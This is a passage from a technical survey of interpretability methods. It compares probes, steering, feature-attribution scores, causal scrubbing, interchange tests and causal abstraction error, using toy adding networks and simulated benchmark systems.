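A probe specifies a variable, the property it detects, but its training involves no interventions, so it can detect information that the network does not use. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network whose three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and whose output depends only on the second. A probe reads x + y perfectly from the first unit, although changing that unit does not affect the output. A probe can also partly predict a variable that the network never computes, as with S in network B. The best possible probe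 for S on B's hidden layer accounts for three quarters of the variance in S.

A linear probe can still provide a hypothesis to test, because an experimenter can patch the direction given by its weights. In network C, a linear probe recovers S exactly, with weights along the direction (1, 2). In the earlier rotation example, patching that direction while holding the perpendicular one fixed gave 10.8 instead of 12. A probe with 100% accuracy can therefore lead to a patch with an IIA of 6.7%. DAS reduces this risk by choosing directions based on what happens when they are patched.

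Researchers also combine these methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces the field's shift from single neurons to learned features, and then to circuits made of sparse features. In terms of abstraction, such a circuit is a change of coordinates followed by a collider test, so it inherits the reconstruction error of the change of coordinates and misses whatever the collider test misses.

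Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations to push the network towards some behaviour, such as a friendlier tone. Geiger and colleagues can express this too, by letting the translation ω cover steering interventions. They warn, however, that steering may succeed on activations that are the same for every input and so play no part in how the network distinguishes inputs. Adding 6 to the first unit of A gives 12 on the input (1, 2, 3), as the S-first explanation predicts for a rise of 6 in S. The same change also gives 12 in B, where S does not exist.

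| Method | High-level model | Interventions | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Input → output | Nearby inputs | Internal steps; distant inputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Input or unit → output | Tiny increases along a line from the reference | What each unit combines or represents |
| Concept effects | Real-world concept → output | Change in the concept | The whole route through text and network |
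| Causal mediation | Input → mediator → output | Mediator takes its value from another input | What the mediator represents |
| Path patching | Connection from sender to receiver | Source value passed along one connection | What information the connection carries |
| Ablation, concept erasure | Input → output ← switch | Overwriting activations or removing a concept | How the network uses the part or concept |
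| Circuit analysis | Input → output ← switch | Cutting every connection outside the circuit | Steps inside the circuit; other behaviours |
| PCA, sparse autoencoders | None until someone assigns variables | None during training | Whether the network uses the directions |
| Probes | A variable for the detected property | None during training | Whether the network uses the property |
| DAS | Any model the researcher chooses | Interchange interventions in learned coordinates | High-level models that nobody proposed |
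| Steering | Control setting → output | Adding a fixed vector | How the network works without steering |

### When different results are not a conflict

The next table shows results for the toy networks. Every row uses the input (1, 2, 3), except the probe's row, which covers all inputs. In network C, a is the first unit.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for x, y, z | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
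| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Effect of raising y by 2 that passes through the first unit | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Output with the first unit set to zero | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Output of the circuit x, y → first unit, z → second unit | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Output after adding 6 to the first unit | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Variance in S that the best probe accounts for | 100% | 75% | 100% |
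| Output after patching the first unit from (5, 4, 6) | 12 | 10 | 14 |

The first two rows are the same for all three networks, as they should be, because the networks respond identically to any change in the digits. Most of the other rows measure how the networks respond to changes in their units, and those responses differ. The first row is enough for someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the digits, but an engineer who plans to delete a unit needs the fourth.

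The failure of the circuit on B is different. It refutes a claim about B, and no choice of question would rescue that claim.

Other work supports reading many disagreements this way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the quantity that each method implicitly estimates and places methods on the causal ladder, a ranking of questions from correlations through interventions to what would have happened in a particular case. A probe supports claims on the lowest rung, and a patch supports claims higher up. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare methods that score input features, training examples and internal components. They find that all three groups use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. For example, researchers have applied the Shapley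 calculation to words, training examples and neurons. The three resulting lists can't contradict each other because they score different things.

### Feature scores as local approximations

Like causal abstraction, the framework in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) is an attempt to put explanation methods into a common form. The paper shows that eight popular scoring methods all fit a simple model to the network near one input. Each method consists of a class of simple models, a rule for generating variations of the input, and a loss that measures the mismatch between the simple model and the network. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average loss over the variations.

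All eight methods use linear models, so they differ only in how they vary the input and in the loss. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a variant of LIME for continuous data) add random noise to the input. Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, and gradient times input uses factors very close to 1. LIME and KernelSHAP set different combinations of features to zero, and Occlusion sets one feature to zero at a time. The loss compares outputs for some methods and gradients for others. Several well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, do not fit the scheme.

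Han and colleagues use this common form to derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any model in the simple class can achieve. No matter how accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest loss is at least d in some other neighbourhood. By the definition of d, every simple model has a loss of at least d on some input, so its largest loss is at least d in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

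One example is the function x² between −1 and 1, with straight lines as the simple models and absolute error as the loss. The best line is horizontal at 0.5, with a largest error of 0.5, so d = 0.5. The tangent at zero, y = 0, is accurate to within 0.01 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, but its error is 1 at inputs −1 and 1.

The theorem guarantees only that some bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. In a more practically relevant experiment from the same paper, the choice of test determined which methods did best. The researchers took a network that predicts life expectancy from data on countries, altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, and measured how much the prediction moved. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead,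 SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

If the network itself belongs to the simple class, then d = 0 and the theorem imposes no constraint. Han and colleagues propose a sanity check for this case, which a method passes if it recovers the network exactly. On the toy networks, whose input–output behaviour is linear, the plain gradient passes because it returns the weights (1, 1, 1), while Integrated Gradients fails because it returns the weights times the input, (1, 2, 3). They therefore recommend noise-based methods for continuous data. But they also show that Integrated Gradients would pass after a small change to the loss that removes the multiplication by the input. The result of the check thus depends on which of the two definitions of a score a method uses, even though both gave equally correct rankings for the flat.

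Methods that delete features face a more serious objection. The function sin(πx) is zero at both x = 1 and x = 0, so deleting the feature by changing x from 1 to 0 has no effect, and the feature's score is zero. Yet the gradient at x = 1 is −π, so even a small change in x changes the output.

In the framework of Geiger and colleagues, local approximation is an approximate abstraction by a two-variable chain. The neighbourhood is the probability distribution over interventions, and the loss is the measure of similarity. Work on local approximation adds a demonstration that the choice of neighbourhood and loss can reverse a ranking.

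### Modelling the person who receives the explanation

Both frameworks so far compare an explanation with the network and leave the reader out. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treat an explanation as something that a teacher selects for a learner. Their framework, Bayesian Teaching, has four components: a target T, which is the fact about the network that the person should come to believe; an explanation e; a model of the learner; and a model of the teacher. The teacher chooses an explanation with probability

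P_teacher(e | T) = P_learner(T | e) · P(e) / Σ P_learner(T | e′) · P(e′),

where the sum runs over all the explanations on offer. P_learner(T | e) is the probability that the person reaches the target belief after seeing e. P(e) is a prior preference, which often favours shorter explanations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher can explain network A with either a list of input scores, which has a prior of 0.6, or the S-first program, which has a prior of 0.4. The target is the belief that A adds x and y before z. The program leads a reader to that belief with probability 0.9 and the scores with probability 0.2. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.36 for the program and 0.12 for the scores, so the teacher picks the program 75% of the time. If only the target changes, to a belief about which digit contributed most to the output, the scores might succeed with probability 0.9 and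 the program with probability 0.6. The teacher then picks the scores 69% of the time.

Yang and colleagues argue that every explanation method contains a learner model, even if its designers never stated one. In RISE, which explains an image classification by keeping some pixels and hiding the rest, the learner is the network, so a good mask is one that still leads the network to the same label. SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, assumes a learner who adds up the scores. The framework relies on user studies to test whether people reason like either of these learners, if possible with separate learner models for groups such as engineers and clinicians.

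*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) uses an explicit learner model to select example images expected to differ in helpfulness. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and interpret a highlighted image by comparing its highlights with those they would have chosen. In a pre-registered study, the theory quantitatively matched participants' predictions of an image classifier's decisions.

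Bayesian Teaching can explain why a correct explanation fails to help anyone, which patching experiments can't do. But it scores an explanation by whether it produces a true belief about the target. If the target is only the network's next prediction, an inaccurate account of the mechanism may still score well, so Bayesian Teaching complements a test of faithfulness but can't replace one.

### Does a shared language give a shared scale?

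Geiger and colleagues hope that approximate abstraction will allow "apples-to-apples comparisons" between methods. It already does for methods that propose coordinates. For S in network C, the better of PCA's two directions has an IIA of 3.2%, the linear probe's direction 6.7% and the invertible linear map 100%. All three are tested in the same way for the same variable, so PCA's low score can't be defended as the right answer to a different question.

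The framework can also relate some explanations that have different numbers of variables. Dropping S from the S-first model leaves a chain in which the output is x + y + z. If the S-first model holds for network A, the chain therefore holds too, but the chain doesn't imply the S-first model. In that sense the S-first model is the stronger explanation, and this comparison doesn't require choosing a scoring rule.

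Outside such cases, the scores are not comparable. LIME's fidelity is an average distance, so 0 is best. A circuit's score might be the share of a behaviour that remains after the cuts, and IIA is the share of patches with the predicted result. Writing all three as approximate abstractions shows that they use different similarities and different distributions over interventions, but it doesn't provide a way to convert one score into another. Requiring every method to use the same similarity and distribution would not be neutral, since the ranking of scoring methods flipped in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

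A single faithfulness score can also be high even when an explanation claims very little. The chain scores 100% on A, B and C, whereas patching the first unit under the S-first model scores 100% on A and 10% on B. A researcher who chose explanations by score alone would never find one that beat the chain, which reveals nothing about the inside of any network. A fair scale must account for how much an explanation claims as well as whether the claim is true.

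Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to build such a scale from description length. They add the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits needed to correct it until it matches the network. They require the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, to within a set tolerance, which excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". They prefer the shortest explanation that qualifies. They also object that causal abstraction assumes the high-level model is known in advance, and they want to find candidate models by searching for short descriptions.

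Gauderis and colleagues concede that only part of an explanation's length in bits is objective. The number of bits needed to describe a network's components and wiring depends only on the network, but the number needed to connect those components to human concepts depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and abilities, a dependence that Yang and colleagues put at the centre of their framework. A shorter description of the network is guaranteed to be a better explanation only if it saves more bits than the connection to human concepts adds. An engineer who works with rotated coordinates every day may find the explanation of network C as simple as that of A, while most other people will take longer to grasp it, and no measurement of the two networks can determine which reader the comparison should use.

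## What an abstraction must preserve, and where the tests disagree

To compare a short explanation with a long one, we first need to know what makes an explanation true of the network. Six requirements cover most of what researchers ask for, and small changes to network A show how an explanation can meet five of them and fail the sixth. The explanation used here has one variable for each of the network's two units, S = x + y and Z = z, and the output is O = S + Z.

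### Six requirements

An explanation should give the same outputs as the network. Changing the final rule to O = S + Z + 1 breaks only this requirement. S and Z still have the right values, and changing either one shifts the output by the right amount, but every prediction is one too high.

An explanation should also predict how interventions affect the output. Suppose a variant of the network computes x + y in its first unit, adds all three digits directly in its second, and outputs the second unit's value. We might explain this network as computing S = x + y, then T = S + z, and then outputting T. Without interventions, all these values are correct on every input. But on (1, 2, 3), forcing the first unit to 9 leaves the output at 6, while the explanation predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

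An explanation can get intermediate values wrong even when both of these requirements hold. For example, network A could have a third unit that holds x and has no effect on the output, and the explanation could add that this unit stores the product xy, which the network never uses. The explanation would then predict the right output under every intervention. But the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 3) both put 1 in the unit, while xy is 2 for the first and 3 for the second, so no value map could read xy from it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) points out that IIA misses such errors because it compares only outputs.

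Unmapped components should have no influence. The S-first model leaves out Z and takes z straight from the input. It still gets the outputs, the values of S and the effects of patching S right. But giving the second unit its value from (5, 4, 6) changes the network's output on (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 9, although the model treats that unit as irrelevant. Read strictly, the definition of constructive abstraction already forbids this, because an intervention on an unmapped unit translates into no change in the high-level model. In that sense, the S-first model abstracts network A only once it has a variable for the stored copy of z. Méloux and colleagues object that most existing measures of abstraction accept the modeller's choice of relevant parts without testing it.

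An abstraction of an abstraction should also be an abstraction of the original network. This always holds for exact abstractions but can fail for approximate ones. Suppose we accept output errors of up to 1. A model that rounds Z down to an even number is always within 1 of the network, and a simpler model that also rounds S down is always within 1 of the first model. But on (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6, the first model outputs 5 and the simpler model outputs 4, so the simpler model's error is 2, which is too large for it to be an acceptable abstraction of the network.

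Finally, an explanation should state the range of inputs for which it holds. If network A capped its output at 27, the largest possible sum of three digits, the explanation would still pass every test on digits, but for (10, 10, 10) it would predict 30 instead of 27. The claim that this network adds three numbers holds only when the numbers are digits. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) includes this requirement in statistical testing by defining a fidelity score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. It then computes confidence intervals that remain valid even if researchers keep checking the results as they come in.

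### When the requirements favour different explanations

An explanation of a trained network can also meet some of these requirements and fail others. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) turns several of them into four axioms. The axioms compare the explanation with the network at every step, both by their intermediate values and by the network's final output when the explanation's result replaces the network's own. Each comparison is made once by running a single step of the explanation on the network's actual values, and again by running the explanation from the start, because small errors may add up across steps. If each of ten steps fails on 1% of inputs, together they can fail on as many as 10%.

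The researchers applied the axioms to a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained it on 2-SAT, the logic problem of determining whether a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false" can all hold at once. According to their explanation, the network first parses the formula into its conditions and then uses 34 neurons to try different assignments of true and false to the variables. They described when these neurons fire in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron has a list of assignments, any of which activates it. The other uses decision trees, in which an assignment can also suppress a neuron.

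Inserting the simpler account into the network changed the network's answer for at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. But the simpler account got the neurons' pattern of activity wrong for up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees. A researcher would therefore choose the simpler account if they looked only at outputs, but the trees if they looked at intermediate values.

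The test of intermediate values also depends on what counts as the same value. For the parsing step, the match was perfect when "x or y" counted as the same condition as "y or x", but the error rate was about 85% when order mattered. In a second case study, on modular addition, the explanation matched perfectly when the researchers treated values with identical downstream effects as equal, but one step failed on every input when they rounded values to one decimal place. Grouping values by their downstream effects removes harmless variation but brings the test closer to a test of outputs alone. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping limits what their axioms can validate.

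### Three tests

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, compares three tests that each check part of what full causal abstraction requires. One is the interchange test of Geiger and colleagues, which makes matching patches to the network and its abstraction and then compares their outputs.

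Another test is causal scrubbing, from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research. It treats an explanation as a list of activation swaps that should not change the network's behaviour. If two inputs give a high-level variable the same value, the matching part of the network may take its activation from either input. A part that the explanation leaves out may take its activation from any input. The experimenter makes these swaps, which therefore never change a value in the high-level model, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

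For the input (1, 2, 3), S and Z are both 3. The first unit may therefore take its activation from (3, 0, 7), where S is also 3, and the second from (8, 5, 3), where Z is also 3. Network A still outputs 6. In network B, whose units hold x and y + z, the same swaps give 3 + 8 = 11, so the explanation fails for B.

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes as many swaps as the explanation allows, using a separate copy of the input for every path through the network. Suppose the input feeds units p and q, p also feeds q, and both feed the output. If an experimenter sets p and q to the values they take on two different inputs, those values determine the output, so it can reflect at most two inputs. Causal scrubbing instead turns the network into a tree, with one copy of p for the direct path to the output and another for the path through q. The output can then combine three inputs.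 In the worst case, the number of paths and the computing time grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Redwood Research scored explanations by how much of the network's performance remained, where 100% is the original error and 0% is the error after shuffling the correct answers. For a transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%, and a more specific one that combined them scored 72%. Redwood also studied induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" predicts B after the next A. A simple explanation of the units responsible scored 35%, and an expanded version scored 86%.

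Jenner had proposed the remaining test, local consistency, in *Research agenda*, a post on formalising abstractions of computations. The test checks one step of the computation at a time. Running a step in the network and then translating the result must give the same value as translating first and then running the step in the high-level model. This requires explicit value maps, which researchers would usually have to learn from data, and an explanation passes if any suitable map exists. Jenner notes that a full copy of the computation and a model with a single state that never changes would both pass, though neither is useful. He therefore also asks that the abstraction be as small as possible and help predict whichever aspects of the output matter. The version in the comparison requires the output to stay untranslated, which normally rules out the single-state model.

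### Explanations that pass one test and fail another

If a network always outputs the same number, an explanation can put any invented circuit before the output and still pass a test that compares only outputs. The interchange test and causal scrubbing both accept such an explanation, but local consistency rejects it if the network's activations do not carry the invented circuit's values.

Causal scrubbing alone accepts an explanation that merely carries the input forward. It has a variable for every unit, and each variable stores everything that reaches it. Different inputs never give a variable the same value, so the experimenter can't make any swaps. The network's behaviour therefore stays the same, and the explanation gets a perfect score whatever the network computes.

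Local consistency can accept an explanation that leaves out half of a mechanism. Suppose two units both hold x + y + z and the output is their average. An explanation that includes only the first unit passes, because the output equals that unit's value on every ordinary input. But on (1, 2, 3), patching the first unit from (5, 4, 6) gives (15 + 6)/2 = 10.5, where the explanation predicts 15, so the interchange test rejects it. Causal scrubbing also rejects the explanation, because it lets the omitted unit take its value from any input.

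Another difference is that causal scrubbing averages the network's behaviour before comparing it, so individual errors can cancel. A commenter on the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* imagined a network that computes sin x, scored by the squared distance between its output and labels that are all zero. If the swaps turned its output into cos x, the average score would stay the same even though almost every output had changed.

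The appendix has a worse case, a guessing game with equal numbers of easy and hard rounds. A correct guess earns 2 points in an easy round and 10 in a hard one, a wrong guess loses 1 point in an easy round and 20 in a hard one, and "I don't know" scores 0. The model can't work out the answers, so it guesses in easy rounds and says "I don't know" in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. According to a false explanation, the model knows the right answer in hard rounds. The swaps replace half of the hard inputs with easy ones on which the model happens to guess that answer. Under the game's rules, the average rises to about 2.6 points. A researcher who sees only the average could mistake this for a success, and the spurious gain could also hide a loss caused by another mistake in the explanation.

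Redwood Research used averages because matching every output would require explaining random noise, even in an untrained network that does nothing interesting. Matching every output would also not be enough, because if a network computes sin x + sin x − sin x from three components, an explanation that names only the first predicts every output correctly.

The result of a test can also depend on how many variables it changes at once. Jenner and colleagues describe a network in which five identical units check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the majority decides, so changing one unit never alters the output. Early versions of the interchange test changed only one variable at a time and therefore accepted a false explanation in which two units check only the lower limit and two check only the upper. Current versions of all three tests allow several changes at once and reject this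 explanation.

| Explanation | Interchange test | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented circuit before a constant output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Every variable stores all it receives | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| One of two duplicate mechanisms | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
| Right on average, wrong on single inputs | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
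| Lower-precision copy of a chaotic simulation | Large error | Large error | Small error |

The last row concerns systems such as a double pendulum, in which tiny rounding errors grow until two simulations diverge completely. Local consistency measures each step separately, so those errors don't build up. An explanation that passes the test for full causal abstraction also passes the interchange test and local consistency, but Jenner and colleagues believe that no other method in this group implies another.

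They regard copying nodes into a tree as the only way in which causal scrubbing is stricter than the alternatives, because it creates mixtures of activations that the other tests never produce. A commenter replied that copying makes hypotheses more expressive, not the test stricter. With separate copies, a researcher can propose that a unit matters to one later unit and no other. Jenner mostly agreed, but was less sure about Redwood Research's wider practice of rewriting a network as any other computation with the same outputs. If every such rewrite is allowed, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation. For example, networks A, B and C are all rewrites of one another in this sense, but the S-first explanation is false of B.

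### A puzzle about restricted inputs

A puzzle posted on the forum LessWrong suggests that even full causal abstraction can misdescribe a mechanism. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first to an intermediate step and from there to the output, and the second has no effect. Suppose the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). An explanation that traces the output to the second input then gives the right values throughout, and it also predicts the effect of forcing the intermediate step to 0 or 1. It is therefore a valid abstraction by the post's definition, but on the excluded input (1, 0) it predicts 0 and the model outputs 1.

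One commenter replied that every abstraction has to assume something about the inputs, because someone can always construct a model that fits the abstraction on the permitted inputs and departs from it elsewhere. The puzzle's author agreed, but said the main point was that the explanation describes the mechanism incorrectly even on the permitted inputs. Another commenter proposed adding the condition "both inputs are equal" to the explanation. The author accepted that this would make the predictions correct but denied that it would make the explanation good.

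Testing the unmapped components would expose the error, since changing the first input alone changes the output. But that change falls outside the permitted range, so the permitted interventions have to go beyond ordinary inputs. Causal scrubbing has the same limitation. Redwood Research notes that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

### Requirements stated as symmetries

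None of the six requirements concerns whether a person can understand the high-level model. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose that a model is interpretable to a given person if it satisfies four symmetries. A symmetry here is a transformation that preserves some structure.

Inference equivariance requires that a person can predict the model's outputs. As with causal abstraction, two routes must give the same result. The person can translate the input into familiar terms and predict the result, or run the model and translate its output. Checking every case is infeasible even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

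Information invariance makes the check manageable by requiring a much smaller summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output. Barbiero and colleagues disqualify standard feature scores because they refer to the original input and don't guarantee that such a summary exists.

Concept-closure invariance requires a translation to preserve meaning. Translating "black" as the French "noir" meets this requirement because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" does not. Even a simple decision tree over single pixels fails because pixels are not human concepts.

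Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the person can reason with. A student who can only add up weighted inputs can't reason with a rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but a researcher who can also use piecewise rules may be able to. Sparse autoencoders fail this requirement, as does any concept-based model that connects its concepts to its output through an arbitrary network.

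The proposal fills a gap in the causal requirements but doesn't replace them. Networks A, B and C produce identical outputs, so inference equivariance holds for all three or for none, and Barbiero and colleagues say that predicting outputs is not enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* also objects that the proposal does not explain how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. It adds that the proposal may create a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook structure that affects behaviour because it does not fit human concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) turns such symmetries into rules for a model's architecture and training, which helps people designing a new model more than people explaining an existing one.

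### Is the strictest test the best one?

Jenner and colleagues are not convinced that it would be better to accept only explanations that pass all these tests. Stricter tests make acceptable explanations harder to find and may require them to cover more of the network. Researchers hope that explanations that pass stricter tests will hold up better on new inputs, but they have little evidence of how much the strictness helps.

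The right test also depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone who plans to edit activations needs to know the effects of interventions throughout the network. Someone who wants to detect anomalies needs an explanation of normal behaviour that stops working when the network does something unusual. A test that is too strict could force the explanation to include the unusual mechanism, and the anomaly would then go undetected.

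Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later wrote that he was unsure what scores such as 20% or 50% meant. He still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but the results helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability research. He now recommends judging methods by their performance on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on toy models. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on artificial examples with known answers, the method could recognise true hypotheses and measure how wrong a false one was, but it also reports limitations.

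No efficient test is likely to reject every false explanation. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* suggests that the problem is probably NP-hard, so no known method could solve it quickly in all cases. It instead proposes a contest in which an opponent may add details to an explanation. If the score then changes a lot, the explanation had left out something important. In the guessing game, the opponent would add the distinction between easy and hard rounds, and the average would fall from 2.6 points back to 0.25. The proposal still lacks a way to combine two explanations that rewrite the same network in incompatible forms.

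## Scoring explanations on systems whose mechanism is known

When tests disagree about an explanation of a trained network, it is hard to tell which test is right, because nobody knows for certain what the network computes. A high score may mean that the explanation is true or that the test is too lenient. To find out which, researchers need systems whose mechanism they already know. On such a system, a sound test gives the true explanation almost no error and a deliberately broken explanation a clearly larger one.

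Méloux and colleagues point out that asking people to judge the explanations would not help, because people often prefer a plausible explanation to a faithful one. They also cite, as a warning, a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording could observe the microprocessor completely but failed to recover a meaningful account of how it worked.

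### Ten systems and more than thirty measures

Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark from ten simulated systems. For each, they wrote down the detailed system, an accepted explanation and the alignment map between the two, then made at least one broken version.

| System | Detailed level | Accepted explanation | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law | Wrong exponent on temperature |
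| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Lotka–Volterra population equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | No diffusion |
| Heat in two dimensions | Grid of vibrating springs | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too strong |
| Magnet | Simulated atoms and their spins | Ising model, in which neighbouring spins interact | Interaction twice too strong |
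| Compiled transformer | Internal states of the network | Program that ranks numbers by size | Ranks reversed |
| Genes in a fly embryo | Six-cell gene network | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Map points to cells that are not neighbours |
| Logic circuit | Single wires | Two-bit addition | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | One-bit addition | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
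| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors | Logic gates, or the instruction set | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

Some of the broken versions change the explanation, some change the alignment map, and some add noise or a fault to the system. A few move the system outside the range where the explanation holds, for example by compressing the gas until its particles interact strongly.

The researchers then ran more than thirty measures on the valid and broken pairs. Observational measures compare only the outputs of the system and the explanation. Functional measures compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Information-theoretic and representational measures, which include probes, assess what information the internal states contain. Causal measures intervene on those states. Each measure had to give a valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least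 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Causal abstraction measures separated the two groups best and applied to the most systems. Several functional and information-theoretic measures gave high errors even to true explanations. The test setup may explain some of these poor results, since a shared computing budget left the Sobol index, one of the functional measures, with too few samples on several systems.

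### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). One round of it works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to force, which ones, and to what values.
2. Pick a random state of the system's matching parts that the alignment map translates into those values, and force the parts into that state.
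3. Run the system and the high-level model, translate the system's result, and measure the distance between the two results.

The CAE is the average distance over many rounds, so an exact abstraction scores 0. This is the top-down version; a bottom-up version first forces random values in the system and then translates them upwards. Both versions give 0 to the same explanations, but their other scores can differ because they sample different interventions.

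The procedure tests the unmapped components by adding a dummy variable that stands for all of them. When a round selects the dummy, the experimenter overwrites every unmapped component with random noise. Nothing changes in the high-level model, because the explanation claims that these components are irrelevant. Any effect on the result therefore counts as error.

The S-first model of network A, for example, has an IIA of 100% but leaves out the second unit. Noise in that unit changes the network's output but not the model's, so the CAE is above 0.

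When one abstraction is built on another, the CAE of the combined abstraction is at most the sum of the two separate errors, provided the distance is of a suitable kind and the interventions at each level match. Under these conditions, suppose a gate-level account of a processor's transistors has an error of 0.02 and an instruction-level account of its gates has an error of 0.03. The instruction-level account of the transistors then has an error of at most 0.05.

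### Six failures that ordinary inputs do not reveal

The researchers also designed six controlled failures, in which a wrong explanation matches the system's ordinary outputs or fails only under particular interventions. They counted a measure as detecting a failure if its scores for the valid and broken versions differed significantly over 100 runs.

| Failure | What the system does | What the explanation claims | IIA | CAE without unmapped components | Full CAE |
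|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | An unmapped resource scales the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Backup path | y is 1 if m is 1, or if unmapped a and b differ | y = m | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, then z = m + 3 | m = 3x, then z = ⅔m + 3 | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Invented step | m = 2x + 1 and, separately, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Detects | Detects | Detects |
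| Unreachable state | y is 1 if m is at least 2 | y is 1 if m is at least 1 (inputs never give m = 1) | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Omitted step | m = 2x + 1, then y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2, directly from x | Misses | Detects | Detects |

No measure outside the causal abstraction family did consistently well on these cases. The case with the wrong intermediate value shows how IIA can miss an error. If the source input is x = 4, the system's m is 8 and its output is 11. The explanation's m is 12, but its output is also 11 because the error in its second rule cancels the error in its first. An interchange intervention gives each model its own value of m, so the outputs always agree. The CAE instead sets m to the same value in both. With m = 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

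Two of the IIA results are puzzling. Patching m should expose the omitted step, because the system's output would change while the explanation's would not. And ordinary source inputs never produce m = 1, so an interchange intervention shouldn't reach the state where the fifth explanation fails. The score of two out of six may therefore partly reflect how the researchers implemented IIA.

Most of the evidence for testing unmapped components comes from the hidden influence and the backup path. At most two of the ten main systems have any unmapped components to perturb (the paper's appendices disagree about the logic circuit). In the others, every part is either mapped or declared "internal", which exempts it from the test. On a neural network, a researcher could use the same label to exempt a component that matters.

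### How many interventions a test needs

For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell the broken explanation from the valid one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements are noisier.

The number of interventions needed to detect a wrong explanation depends on how often it is wrong. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank between 2 and 15 numbers, and paired each with an explanation that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. With ℓ numbers, this is one case in ℓ, and a 95% chance of detecting the error required about 2.5ℓ interventions. In general, finding an error that affects a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions, regardless of the network's depth or width. If an explanation is wrong for 1% of inputs, 30 random tests have a 74% chance of missing every error, and it takes about 300 to reduce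 that chance to 5%.

The gas simulation also shows how the CAE scores approximate explanations. The ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02 for a thin gas, and the error rose steadily as the gas became denser. The van der Waals equation accounts for the size and attraction of the particles, and its error stayed below 0.05 up to a higher density. Both failed almost completely at high densities.

In the thin gas, the van der Waals equation had the lower error for pressure (0.014 against 0.023), but the higher error for volume (0.052 against 0.040) and temperature (0.044 against 0.028). Each number comes from only ten samples, too few to rank two good explanations.

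The benchmark's systems are also very different from the networks that most researchers want to explain. Only one of the ten is a neural network, and in the main comparison it ranks just three numbers. Someone also has to supply both the explanation and the alignment map that the CAE scores, and a map can be made complicated enough to get a good score.

### Confidence bounds that survive repeated checking

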